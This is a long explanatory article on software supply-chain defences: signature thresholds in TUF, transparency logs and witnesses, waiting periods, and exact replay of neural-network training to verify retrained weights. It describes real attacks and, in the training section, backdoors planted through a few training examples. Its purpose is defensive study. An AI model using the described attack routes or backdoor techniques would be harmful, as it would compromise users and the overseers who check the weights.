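If a package's developer has one key, an attacker who steals it can still publish a malicious update. Shai-Hulud, the npm worm, searched developers' machines for this kind of secret. The specification lets each delegated role have a signature threshold too, but that only helps packages with more than one developer.

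### Replacing a stolen key

In August 2008 an intruder got into the server that Fedora used to sign its packages. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed the passphrase on that same server. Fedora had no safe way to give users a new key, so it sent one in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have obtained.

In TUF, the root role replaces the keys of all the other roles by signing a new root list. Changing the root keys requires signatures from both the old and the new key holders. If version 1 of the list requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then version 2 needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A computer that has been offline for years can work through the versions in order to reach the current keys.

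An attacker who controls the download server can hold back the new root list. If the attacker also has enough targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, they could keep signing fresh lists, and a laptop that never receives the new root list would accept them until its old one expired. Samuel and colleagues think the root lists of some projects can reasonably last several years, since frequent signing exposes the root keys. A year seems safer for software that people are likely to attack, though the key holders would have to come together more often.

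If attackers steal enough root keys, the project cannot recover securely through the update channel and must reach users some other way. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over users' machines.

### What each stolen key is worth

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys, assuming that the attacker can also answer the updater's requests. These are the main cases:

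| Roles the attacker controls | Install malicious software | Hide new updates | Mix versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another list expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root list expires | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root list expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

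The fourth row slightly overstates the protection. The timestamp key is on a server, and the snapshot key often is too, so a thief who can get the targets keys may well have both already. Most of the protection comes from keeping the targets and root keys offline and requiring several of each.

TUF would have made the cPGuard upload key much less useful to the attacker. The fake versions would not have matched any list signed with the targets keys, so the customers' servers would have refused them. The attacker also copied three of OPSSHIELD's cloud servers, and would probably have found any online keys there. With those, the attacker could have hidden real updates for a while or mixed old versions. Installing the malicious script would have required the offline keys, or a key holder who signed whatever was in the storage without checking it.

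### How much a threshold helps

Suppose thieves get hold of each signer's key with probability $p$, independently of the others. They can forge an update if they have at least $k$ of the $n$ keys, which happens with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

For three of five signers and $p = 0.05$, the three terms are

$$10 \times 0.05^3 \times 0.95^2 + 5 \times 0.05^4 \times 0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.00116$$

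or about 0.12 per cent. With a single signer it would be 5 per cent, so the threshold makes forgery about 43 times less likely. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, because, as Samuel and colleagues concede, nobody can put a reliable number on the risk that a key is stolen.

Any $n-k+1$ signers can also block an update by refusing to sign, because that leaves only $k-1$ of the $k$ signatures needed. If three of five signatures are required, any three signers can do this. The table includes the chance that too few signers are available to approve an honest update, if each is unavailable with probability 5 per cent, for instance because of a lost key or a holiday.

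| Rule | Chance of a forged update | Signers who can block an update | Chance of too few signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

In the second row, any of five maintainers can publish a release alone, which makes the project more than four times as exposed as one with a single maintainer.

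Samuel and colleagues suggest that a small project could start by requiring signatures from both of two keys. This is sensible for the targets role, since the root role can replace a lost targets key. It is a bad rule for the root role, because a new root list needs signatures from two of the old keys, so losing one would make the list impossible to replace. Requiring two of three keys avoids this problem with one extra key.

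Blocking an update also does harm if the update contains an urgent fix. OPSSHIELD had to get a corrective version to its customers quickly, and a threshold would have meant finding several signers at short notice. Blocking is a bigger problem when signers come from rival blocs, because one side may refuse for reasons unrelated to the update.

### When the signers share a weakness

The figure of 0.12 per cent depends on independence. Suppose all five signers receive the finished file from one build server and sign whatever it gives them. If intruders control that server with probability 5 per cent, the chance of a malicious update is 5 per cent again, plus the small chance that thieves collect three keys. In general, if one event with probability $c$ compromises everybody at once, the total risk is

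$$c + (1-c)P$$

With three of five signers and $c$ of only 1 per cent, this comes to about 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times the figure for independent signers, and requiring more signatures hardly helps.

Requiring signatures from five people at SolarWinds would not have stopped the backdoored Orion update, because all five would have signed it. Keeping the key in secure hardware doesn't help either. In 2008 an intruder at Red Hat got several malicious versions of OpenSSH signed with the company's key, although Red Hat believed the key had never left its custom hardware. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

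Signers can share weaknesses in less obvious ways. Keys on the same computer amount to a single key, and a small organisation with too many keys to look after is likely to store them this way. If one program generated all the keys, a flaw in it may expose them all, so Samuel and colleagues recommend using different kinds of key and different software to make them. They also discuss governments that compel companies to issue false certificates. A government could put the same pressure on signers, which is a reason not to have $k$ of them in one country.

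### Separate signatures or one joint signature

TUF attaches a list of ordinary signatures. The updater checks each one and must count the different keys used rather than the signatures, because otherwise a thief with one key could reach the required number by signing several times. The specification states this rule repeatedly.

In a threshold signature scheme, the signers instead jointly produce a single signature, which the updater checks against a single public key. FROST, a well-known scheme of this type, never stores the private key in one place. The key is the value at zero of a secret polynomial $f$ of degree $k-1$, and signer $i$ holds only the share $f(i)$. Any $k$ shares determine the polynomial, while $k-1$ shares give no information about $f(0)$. To sign, $k$ holders each compute a partial result from their share, and these combine into a valid signature without anyone reconstructing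 the key.

The joint signature stays the same size however many people sign. Qin, Luan and colleagues measured the overhead of the simpler list of separate signatures, in a system that installs software packages on robots, in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026). The file holding the signatures grew from 457 bytes for one signer to 1,200 bytes for three, and checking a batch of 1,000 packages took about 2.5 times as long. They kept the list because FROST requires the signers to interact when they create the key and whenever they sign.

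The list of separate signatures is probably the better choice for software updates, where 743 extra bytes hardly matter. It shows who approved a release, so people know whom to ask if the release turns out to be bad. An ordinary joint signature doesn't show who approved it. Users also can't tell from a joint signature whether the signers really split the key or one person has all of it.

### Where these designs are in use

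In 2010, Samuel and colleagues compared 16 updaters and configurations, including those of Firefox, Google and the main Linux distributions. Those that used signed files required a signature from only one key. Many either relied on the encrypted connection to the server to show that the list of updates was current or had no way to show it.

In 2020, Python's developers accepted a proposal for PyPI to sign its index using TUF's roles, but the work was still unfinished in 2024. PyPI also has provenance statements, but these do not require a second person to agree to an update.

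Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces long-lived private keys with certificates that expire quickly and are tied to a login, and records signatures in a public log. A developer has no permanent key to lose, but whoever controls the login or the automated workflow can still sign alone. Sigstore distributes its own trusted keys through TUF, however, and in 2021 it set up a root role in which three of five key holders must sign.

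Uptane adapts TUF to cars, whose many small computers receive updates over the air. It uses two repositories: one holds the signed software images, and the other, called the director, specifies what each car should install. The car's computers check updates themselves, so an attacker who controls the director cannot make them accept software the attacker wrote. The manufacturer remains the highest authority, which suits cars but would not suit parties who distrust each other.

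TUF requires little computing. Qin and colleagues found that an updater using TUF on a laptop needed about 11 milliseconds to fetch and check all four lists for the first time, and the lists took up about 5 kilobytes. Looking after the keys is the greater burden. Qin and colleagues argue that TUF suits organisations with disciplined operations teams, and that many robot operators have one or two engineers for dozens of machines. They are promoting an alternative, but their objection applies equally to a volunteer project like xz.

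### Would two of three have stopped xz?

Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure, so TUF is not meant to stop either the SolarWinds or the xz attack. In the xz attack, the malicious maintainer, Jia Tan, was entitled to sign releases.

Qin and colleagues suggest that a signature threshold would have made the xz attack harder. They imagine a rule that each xz release needs signatures from two of three people: the project's maintainer, a co-maintainer at a Linux distribution and an independent auditor. Tan would then have had to compromise a second key or get a second person to approve the release. Qin and colleagues say that their analysis is theoretical and that the rule works only if each signer really reviews the code.

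They ran 15,000 simulated attacks against rules requiring one of one, two of three and three of three signatures, and the detection rates were identical. But this doesn't settle whether requiring more signatures helps, because the simulated attackers were strangers, forgers, people replaying old packages and the like. None of them held a currently trusted signer's key, which is the case a threshold is meant to handle.

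A second signer of xz 5.6.0 would probably have found the backdoor only by comparing the release archive with the repository, and that check would have worked just as well without a signature. But nothing obliged Lasse Collin or anyone else to make the comparison. Requiring a second signature is useful because it holds back the release until somebody has had the chance to do so. A rule that said only "two of three must sign" would still have left busy signers to choose what to check. Tan published version 5.6.1 within hours of replacing the test files, and a second signer asked to approve the supposed bug fix that evening might well have approved it.

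The choice of signers also matters. If Tan had been able to nominate the second key holder, the key could have gone to a persona like "Hans Jansen". Qin and colleagues avoid this by taking two of the three signers from outside the project.

One proposal for SolarWinds would require signatures from any two of the company, an outside build service and the customer. This helps only if the second signer builds its Orion software separately. Customers don't have the source code, so they could only confirm that the file came from SolarWinds.

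### CHAINIAC: signers who check the build first

CHAINIAC, an update system proposed in 2017, makes the check part of the signing process. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), which proposes a competing design, describes its main parts. Other developers must confirm each code submission with their own signatures. Build verifiers then build the release to see whether the published file comes from that source. Independent servers called witnesses add a collective signature, which assures users that they are all getting the same release and that it is recent. Each release also contains hashes of earlier ones, so nobody can change the release history unnoticed.

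This removes the shared build server from the earlier calculation, and would have defeated the swap at SolarWinds. If three of five verifiers must each have built the same file on their own machine, and intruders control each machine independently with probability 5 per cent, the risk from tampered builds falls back to 0.12 per cent.

Whether the verifiers would catch the xz backdoor depends on whether they build from the source code that other developers have confirmed, which lacked Tan's trigger, or from the release archive, which contained it. A malicious change that gets past the other developers would also get past the verifiers.

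CHAINIAC also needs reproducible builds. On PyPI, only about one attempted rebuild in ten gave an identical file, so honest verifiers would have to reject most releases or accept a looser comparison.

Another drawback is that packages that take hours to build are released later. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* instead proposes that independent monitors rebuild each package after publication, with the evidence kept in a public log. Updates go out sooner, and the paper argues that the log gives investigators better evidence than CHAINIAC does.

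That protects later users better than the first ones. The cPGuard attacker reached about 2,950 servers in little over an hour, so a monitor that finished its rebuild that afternoon would have been too late for them. Routine updates can usually wait a few hours for the verifiers. An urgent fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already using is harder to delay. A project could reasonably release it with the ordinary threshold of signatures and rebuild it afterwards, as long as it doesn't routinely label updates "urgent".

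## Recording every release in a public log

Monitors who check releases after publication need a complete list of a project's releases, and the list is no use if an attacker can edit it. A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without detection. An entry usually holds a package's name, a version number and the hash of the file. Users can then check that they have the same file as everyone else who installed that version, which customers of the French cloud company OVHcloud could not do in October 2026. The log doesn't show whether the file is safe.

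### New files under old version numbers

OVHcloud publishes a command-line tool that customers use to manage their servers. On 19 October 2026 an attacker replaced the files of five existing releases on the tool's official GitHub page. The replacements stayed up for 94 minutes, from 14:47 to 16:21, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026). Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's chief executive, said the program the attacker added was meant to retrieve secrets from the user's disk.

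The attacker used a contributor's GitHub account. According to Clubic's *OVHcloud : un pirate a glissé un logiciel espion dans plusieurs versions* ("a hacker slipped spyware into several versions"), the contributor worked on documentation but had permission to change the tool's repository and releases. In 25 minutes the attacker replaced the archives of versions 0.11.0 to 0.15.0, which OVHcloud had published between April and September. The attacker then replaced checksums.txt, the list of hashes on the same page. The official installation script did not check downloads against this list, and a user who did so would have found a match.

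The source code and the build system were clean. A rebuild from source would not have matched the new files, but few people would think to rebuild a version that had been out for weeks.

One customer had copied an archive's hash into its own build system weeks or months earlier. Its builds failed as soon as the file changed, and it reported the problem publicly. *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (Bisi, 2026) recommends that everyone record hashes this way, because "a version number is a pointer that can be moved".

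In March 2026 other attackers changed 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, which runs a security scanner inside automated builds, to point to malicious code. The release information did not visibly change, according to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* (2026). In May Datadog Security Labs (2026) found a malicious file under the genuine version label on the real release page of Cemu, a games-console emulator.

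GitHub already offered a way to prevent file swaps, described in *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025). A project can lock its releases so that nobody can add, change or delete a file, or move the version label, after publication. Klaba blamed the incident on OVHcloud's failure to switch this option on. Using it would have stopped the replacement completely, which a log cannot do.

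The option does not lock releases that a project published before switching it on, unless the project republishes them, as sysdesign-wiki's *Immutable releases are now generally available on GitHub* (2025) explains. Someone with publishing rights could still issue a malicious version 0.15.1. Users also depend on GitHub to enforce the lock, although GitHub's documentation, *Immutable releases*, describes a signed record of each release that they can check. A transparency log lets them check the operator of the record as well.

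### Checking that a file is in the log

Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator computes the hash of each one, $h_1$ to $h_8$, and then hashes them together in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing one value after the other. The operator hashes the four results in pairs to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, then hashes those two to get a single value called the root. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, so the root acts as a fingerprint of the whole list. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and the signed note is called a checkpoint.

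An updater that has downloaded the file in entry 3 can check it without downloading the other seven entries.

1. It computes $h_3$ from the package name, the version number and the hash of the file it actually received.
2. It gets three hashes from the operator: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$.
3. It computes $h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$, then $h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$, then $H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$.
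4. It compares the result with the root in the signed checkpoint.

The three hashes are an inclusion proof. If someone had swapped the file, $h_3$ would be different, and nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that would still produce the same root.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and therefore one hash to the proof. A billion is about $2^{30}$, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes, while a list of all the hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

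### Checking that the log only grew

The log's operator could delete an embarrassing entry and sign a new root. To detect this, the updater keeps the last checkpoint it received and requests a consistency proof, which shows that the old list is the beginning of the new one.

Suppose the log had six entries at the last check. Its root was then

$$R_6 = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56})$$

and the updater has stored $R_6$. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The updater first checks that $h_{1234}$ and $h_{56}$ give the stored $R_6$. It then checks that

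$$H\big(h_{1234} \,\|\, H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78})\big)$$

equals the new root. Both roots use the same $h_{1234}$ and $h_{56}$, so the first six entries cannot have changed. If the operator had altered entry 2, no single value of $h_{1234}$ would satisfy both checks. These proofs also stay short as the log grows.

### Split views and witnesses

The proofs show only that the file and the history agree with the checkpoint the updater received. A dishonest operator, or a thief with the operator's key, could keep one tree for the public and another, containing a malicious version, for a single victim. In this attack, called a split view, all of the victim's checks would pass.

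It is harder for a log server to keep deceiving a victim than to start. Cox and Valsorda (2019), whose *Proposal* sets out the design of the log used by the Go programming language, point out that the server must always show the false tree to the victim and never to anyone else. If the victim's computer receives even one public checkpoint, the consistency proof fails, and the victim has two signed checkpoints that cannot both be true, which proves that the server cheated. However, an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection might be able to prevent this.

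Witnesses make a split view much harder. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is correct. The updater then refuses any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. Slides published by IACR, an association of cryptographers, show an example checkpoint for a log of 109,482 entries. It is a few lines of text with the log's name, size, root and signatures. An inclusion proof for that log would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. A project could send both the checkpoint and the proof with the file, so the updater would not have to contact the log.

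The number of witness signatures the updater requires determines how many dishonest witnesses the operator needs to get two conflicting histories signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and the updater requires two signatures. The operator could show one history to two witnesses and another to two others, and all four would countersign honestly. If the updater requires three, any two groups of three share at least one witness, who would refuse to sign the second history if honest. In general, two groups of $k$ witnesses out of $n$ share at least $2k-n$ members. If the updater requires four of five, the groups share at least three, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses, but two absent witnesses would be enough to hold up every new checkpoint.

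Witnesses don't interpret the entries, so witnessing takes few resources, and they could countersign a log of confidential files such as inspector weights. The 2026 OSS NA conference talk *The Architecture of Accountability* lists shared specifications for checkpoints and witnessing. A common format lets one witness serve many logs.

### Who has to read the log

Witnesses won't notice a malicious release that the operator has logged in the normal way, so somebody has to read the entries. Valsorda compares logging without monitoring to signing without verification in his article *Building a transparent keyserver*.

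Maintainers are the obvious people to check the log entries for their own packages. With an automatic alert for each new entry, they would learn within minutes about a release they hadn't made. This helps against someone who has stolen a maintainer's credentials, but it would not have helped with the backdoored xz 5.6.0, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and would have ignored the alert.

Other monitors can look for two entries with the same version number but different hashes, which an honest project has almost no reason to create. If OVHcloud's installation script had required an inclusion proof, it would have refused the swapped files because their hashes were not in the log. The attacker might have been able to log the new hashes, depending on who had permission to add entries, but then any monitor could have spotted the conflicting entries.

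Independent rebuilders can also use the log as their list of files to check, though not for a product like Orion, whose source is private.

Certificate Transparency, an older system that logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity, is good evidence that monitoring can work. Google's employees used it to discover certificates for Google's sites that the company had not requested.

A public log protects best against an attacker who gives one victim a special version, or who quietly changes a version after people have examined it. It protects much less against a malicious release that goes to everyone, as in the SolarWinds and xz attacks. In both cases, it would have helped investigators by giving them a reliable record of which files were published and when.

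### The Go checksum database

Go programs use modules, packages of other people's code that may be stored on any public server. The Go tool records each module's hash when a developer first downloads it and rejects later downloads of that version if the code has changed. Originally, the tool could not check the first download. It now checks the hash against a transparency log run by Google whenever a developer adds or upgrades a public module. If the log has no entry for that version, the log's server fetches the module and adds one.

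Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". Even a module's author cannot change a version once Go's checksum database has recorded it. If the database doesn't respond, the download stops, because otherwise an attacker could block the connection and supply any code. OVHcloud's tool is written in Go, and users who installed it with Go's own command were safe because the attacker had not changed the source code. The database would also have protected them if the attacker had moved the version labels.

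Cox and Valsorda considered a threshold design, in which three or five organisations would run separate servers and the majority's answer would be accepted. They rejected it because it costs more and leaves no evidence if an attacker quietly compromises a majority. A single log with outside auditors gives a better chance of discovering the attack, though only after it has happened.

Google alone operates the log, and the 2019 design relies on volunteers instead of witnesses. Cox and Valsorda hoped that organisations running proxies, which pass on copies of modules, would also audit the log, and The Go Blog repeated the hope that the Go community would provide auditors. Source Spotter is one such auditor. According to its *Checksum Database Auditor*, developers can send it the checkpoint stored on their computer to learn whether both have received the same history. Because this takes a separate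 command, most developers probably never do it.

Keeping a permanent copy of each release can also help an attacker. The attacker could publish a malicious version, wait until Google's servers had recorded and copied it, and then point the version label at harmless code. Anyone reading the repository would see the harmless code, while the Go tool would keep downloading the malicious copy. Reviewers should therefore read the code that the tool downloads.

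### Sigstore and Android

Rekor is the public log of Sigstore, a free signing service. It matters more in Sigstore than a log would in a system with permanent keys, because Sigstore's certificates are short-lived and a log entry shows that a signature was made before the certificate expired. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) announced a Sigstore-based system for signing records of builds, and the package manager Homebrew was one of that system's first public users.

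Rekor also doesn't check whether the releases it records are malicious. npm's provenance statements use Sigstore, so the malicious TanStack releases of May 2026 presumably produced properly signed entries in the log.

Google has kept a public log of the official system software for its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Android apps get public verification* (2026). In 2026 it extended the idea to its own Android apps and to system services that it updates separately. *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek's first-hand account of the project, says the new log is independently witnessed and presents it as a way to defeat covert updates. For example, if a company gave in to government pressure and sent a special version of an app to one person's phone, it would have to either log that version, where anyone could find it, or leave the phone with an app that has no entry.

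Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the log covers Google's production apps released after 1 May 2026. Apps last updated before then are absent, so for now a missing entry is only weak evidence that an app is not genuine. The article describes a log that users and researchers can check, which is weaker protection than a phone that refuses to install unlogged apps. Anyone with the skill can do the checking, because Google publishes the log's tree and the key needed to verify its checkpoints.

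These logs help against stolen keys, because a thief who signed a fake app would also have to put it in the log. They help less against code that an intruder inserts during the build, although an overview by Google lists both dangers among those the logs address. Google would believe it was publishing its own work, so the app would get an ordinary entry.

### How long malicious releases lasted

Even when a log is well watched, monitors can spot a bad release only after it is published. Users can give them time by waiting a few days before installing anything new, but whether this helps depends on how quickly people discover malicious releases.

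In another npm case, on 11 July 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of jscrambler, a code-protection tool. Fortuna's *Security Incident Postmortem* (2026) reports that the company noticed within seconds and released a clean version the same day. On 17 February 2026, also on npm, attackers published a malicious version of Cline, an AI coding assistant. VPNCentral's *Cline CLI npm Package Hijacked for 8 Hours* (2026) reports that it was available from 3:26 a.m. until about 11:30 a.m.

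Some of the shorter times in the table are how long the malicious version was available or was the latest version, because nobody has published the exact moment of discovery.

| Case | Time to discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| jscrambler, July 2026 | Seconds | Yes |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes | Yes |
| dforge-mcp, September 2026 | About 36 minutes | Yes |
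| cPGuard, November 2026 | About 70 minutes, possibly up to 12 hours | Yes |
| bee-js, November 2026 | About 75 minutes | Yes |
| OVHcloud, October 2026 | 94 minutes | Only if counted from the new file's appearance |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 33 days | No |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | More than eight months | No |

At OVHcloud, the waiting rule would have failed if it had used the version's release date, because version 0.15.0 was already weeks old when the attacker replaced its files. The installer should count from when that exact hash first appeared in a log. The new file would then have been minutes old, and OVHcloud would have removed it long before the wait ended.

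Most of the cases in the table support waiting a week, but they are a biased sample because they include only attacks that somebody found. Companies continuously scan new npm releases for known kinds of malware, and many of the malicious packages ran their code during installation, which makes them easier to detect. Dormant code can outlast a seven-day wait, as the backdoor in Orion would have.

In the faster cases, it seems that most bad releases would have been noticed even if everyone had waited to install them, contrary to a common objection. Jscrambler noticed its own bad release, outside researchers found the one at Tensorlake, and the OVHcloud customer's build stopped because the hash was wrong. None of them had to become a victim first. The xz backdoor was different, because Andres Freund found it on a computer that was already running it. If he had waited an extra week to install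 5.6.0, he would probably have found it about a week later.

A much longer wait before installing updates would have protected against the xz backdoor. Linux distributions that delay adding new versions to their stable releases had this protection without suspecting anything, and OVHcloud told customers in *Backdoor in xz/liblzma (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) that none of its ready-made Linux images contained the backdoor.

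### When waiting is the greater risk

On 21 October 2026, two days after the attack on OVHcloud's tool, the developers of PHP, which many websites run on, fixed two flaws rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Either could let an attacker take over a server remotely without logging in, according to OVHcloud's *Recap* (2026). A server that followed a strict seven-day rule would have stayed vulnerable until 28 October.

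OVHcloud's response took four days and covered more than 6 million websites running 15 versions of PHP, eight of which no longer received official fixes. Its engineers added a firewall rule to filter out attacks, installed updated packages and adapted the fixes to the older versions. An administrator who is unsure about a new release could use a similar firewall rule to gain some time, though it may miss a variation of the attack.

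Not every fix is this urgent. A week's delay would have done no harm against WannaCry, which came two months after the fix. But the people waiting cannot know in advance how quickly they need a fix, and it is reasonable to treat a remotely exploitable flaw rated 9.2 as urgent.

A sensible rule is to wait a week before installing an update, with an exception for security fixes. Attackers can exploit that exception, because whoever controls the update channel can also write the release notes and describe a malicious version as an urgent fix. The reason for skipping the wait should therefore come from someone outside the channel, such as a distribution's security team that has read the change.

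That team can also reduce how much new code users have to accept in a hurry. Distributions often apply only the lines that fix the flaw to the version they already ship, and leave the rest of the new release for later. A reviewer can realistically check twenty changed lines in an afternoon, and an attacker has far fewer places to hide anything in them.

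## Replaying the training that produced new weights

Reviewers can repeat the training to test the maintainer's account of how retrained weights were produced, because they cannot check the weights by reading them, as they would a short security fix. If they get the same file, bit for bit, the weights came from the declared training and nobody altered them afterwards.

Replaying the training is an independent rebuild applied to a neural network. As with the rebuilds on PyPI, the problem is that two honest attempts usually produce different files.

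### The training recipe as source code

The training recipe takes the place of the source code. It consists of the data, the training code, the settings, the random seed and the starting weights.

| Software | Retraining | What changes for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training recipe | People can read code, but the data may run to billions of words |
| Compiler and other tools | Training software and chips | The type of chip can affect the result |
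| Build | Training run | It can take weeks on dozens of chips |
| Bootstrap seed | Starting weights | They may be billions of unreadable numbers |
| Shipped file | Weights | No tool turns them back into readable source |

A maintainer would usually update an inspector by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing model a little further on new examples, such as violations that the last version missed.

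In one respect a training run is easier to check than a build, because it is a long sequence of similar steps:

$$S_t = T(S_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the complete state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the batch of examples used in that step, and $T$ is the calculation that updates the state. The state includes the weights and, according to *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the running averages that the training program keeps of past corrections, the position in the random number sequence and the place in the data. Omitting any of these can change the result.

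If the trainer saves these states and publishes a hash of each, a checker can load the state after step 41, run step 42 and compare the result's hash with the published one. If the starting state is the declared one and every step passes, the final weights must be the ones the recipe produces. Checkers can divide up the steps and work at the same time, although the trainer had to run them in order.

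The checkers have to cover every step, though. If a trainer swapped in different weights during step 42 and computed every later step correctly from those weights, only a check of step 42 would fail.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The result of a calculation therefore depends on when the rounding happens. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in two different orders:

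$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;\to\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

Training usually runs on GPUs, which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combine the partial sums. The split depends on the GPU's number of cores, the size of its caches and sometimes on which data arrives first. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and seed and every available setting for repeatable results. The weights still drifted apart, because each step starts from the slightly different results of the previous step.

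Other differences come from the following sources.

- **Fused operations.** Some chips calculate $a \times b + c$ in one go and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three digits, $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$ gives 0.0088 the first way and 0.01 the second.
- **Numbers very close to zero.** Apple's GPUs replace the tiniest numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.
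- **Random numbers.** Training uses them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. The same seed gives different sequences on different makes of chip.
- **Data order.** Ordinary training software deals out the examples according to how many GPUs there are, so changing the number of GPUs changes which examples the model sees together.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine. That would be enough if every checker had the trainer's type of chip, but rival states may not be able to buy it, or may not want their checks to depend on a single manufacturer.

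### Proof-of-learning and its rebuttals

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a scheme in which the trainer saves intermediate weights and a verifier repeats some stretches of the run, preferring those where the weights changed most. The verifier accepts results that are close enough to the trainer's.

An attacker who controls the training could exploit the tolerance by repeatedly shifting the model within the allowed margin until the small changes add up. Srivastava and colleagues cite three studies from 2022 and 2023 that showed how to forge such proofs or found cases where they fail. A later method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud resists several of these attacks, but it assumes that a model temporarily fits its most recent examples unusually well, which may not always be true. Any approximate check also has trouble detecting backdoors, since a few training examples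 can be enough to plant one.

Srivastava and colleagues aimed for exact agreement instead. Their trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need and rounds after each layer of the network, which removes most of the small differences between chips. Rounding fails to remove a difference when a value lies very close to a rounding boundary, because one GPU might get 0.4999 and round down while another gets 0.5001 and rounds up. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

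The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a fine-tune of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights as proof-of-learning does. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. A dishonest trainer could choose some roundings to its own advantage, but it has little room to do so because an auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step.

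They also adapted a way to settle disputes with little computation. The trainer and the auditor each put the hashes of their saved weights in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first point of disagreement, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run of 80,957 steps with a hash for each. A judge then has to repeat only that step to see who is wrong. Gensyn's *Verde* narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within the step.

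### How Open-1B made its run repeatable

Gensyn builds a network for running AI calculations on other people's computers. Its *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose whole training run outsiders can repeat exactly on different kinds of hardware. Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that this works. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a betting platform where repeatable AI calculations are meant to decide the outcomes and trading fees support the company's digital token. The performance figures are Gensyn's own, but it has published the data, saved states and auditing software, so others can test the main claim.

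Gensyn's RepOps library performs each calculation the same way on every supported machine. It adds numbers in a fixed order, never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and replaces the tiniest numbers with zero on every machine because Apple's GPUs do. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers stay the same however the work is split.

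The order of the training data also had to be reproducible, so the seed determines a single sequence of text windows, $W_0, W_1, W_2$ and so on, each 4,097 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). With $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ loads every window $W_m$ for which $m$ divided by $R$ leaves remainder $r$. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a window but not the sequence. The GPUs also have to combine their results in a fixed order, so Gensyn replaced the standard communication routines with its own.

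Training took 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and used 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published a hash for every step and the complete state for every hundredth step. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restart repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared the new hashes with the earlier ones.

### What an auditor replays

An auditor with a single machine can check any step of the main phase of training as follows.

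1. Load the state just before the step. Gensyn saved only every hundredth state, so reaching the right one presumably means replaying up to 99 earlier steps from the last saved state.
2. Use the seed and the public dataset to work out which 1,152 text windows the step used.
3. Do the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, at 24 windows each.
4. Add up the results in the cluster's order. The original run used six computers with eight GPUs each, so the auditor adds the eight results within each computer in order, then combines the computers in pairs.
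5. Update the weights, hash the new state and compare it with the published hash.

The speeds Donaghy and colleagues report for one eight-GPU computer imply that a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for such a step, or about 25 hours for a hundred steps. An ordinary laptop would take far longer.

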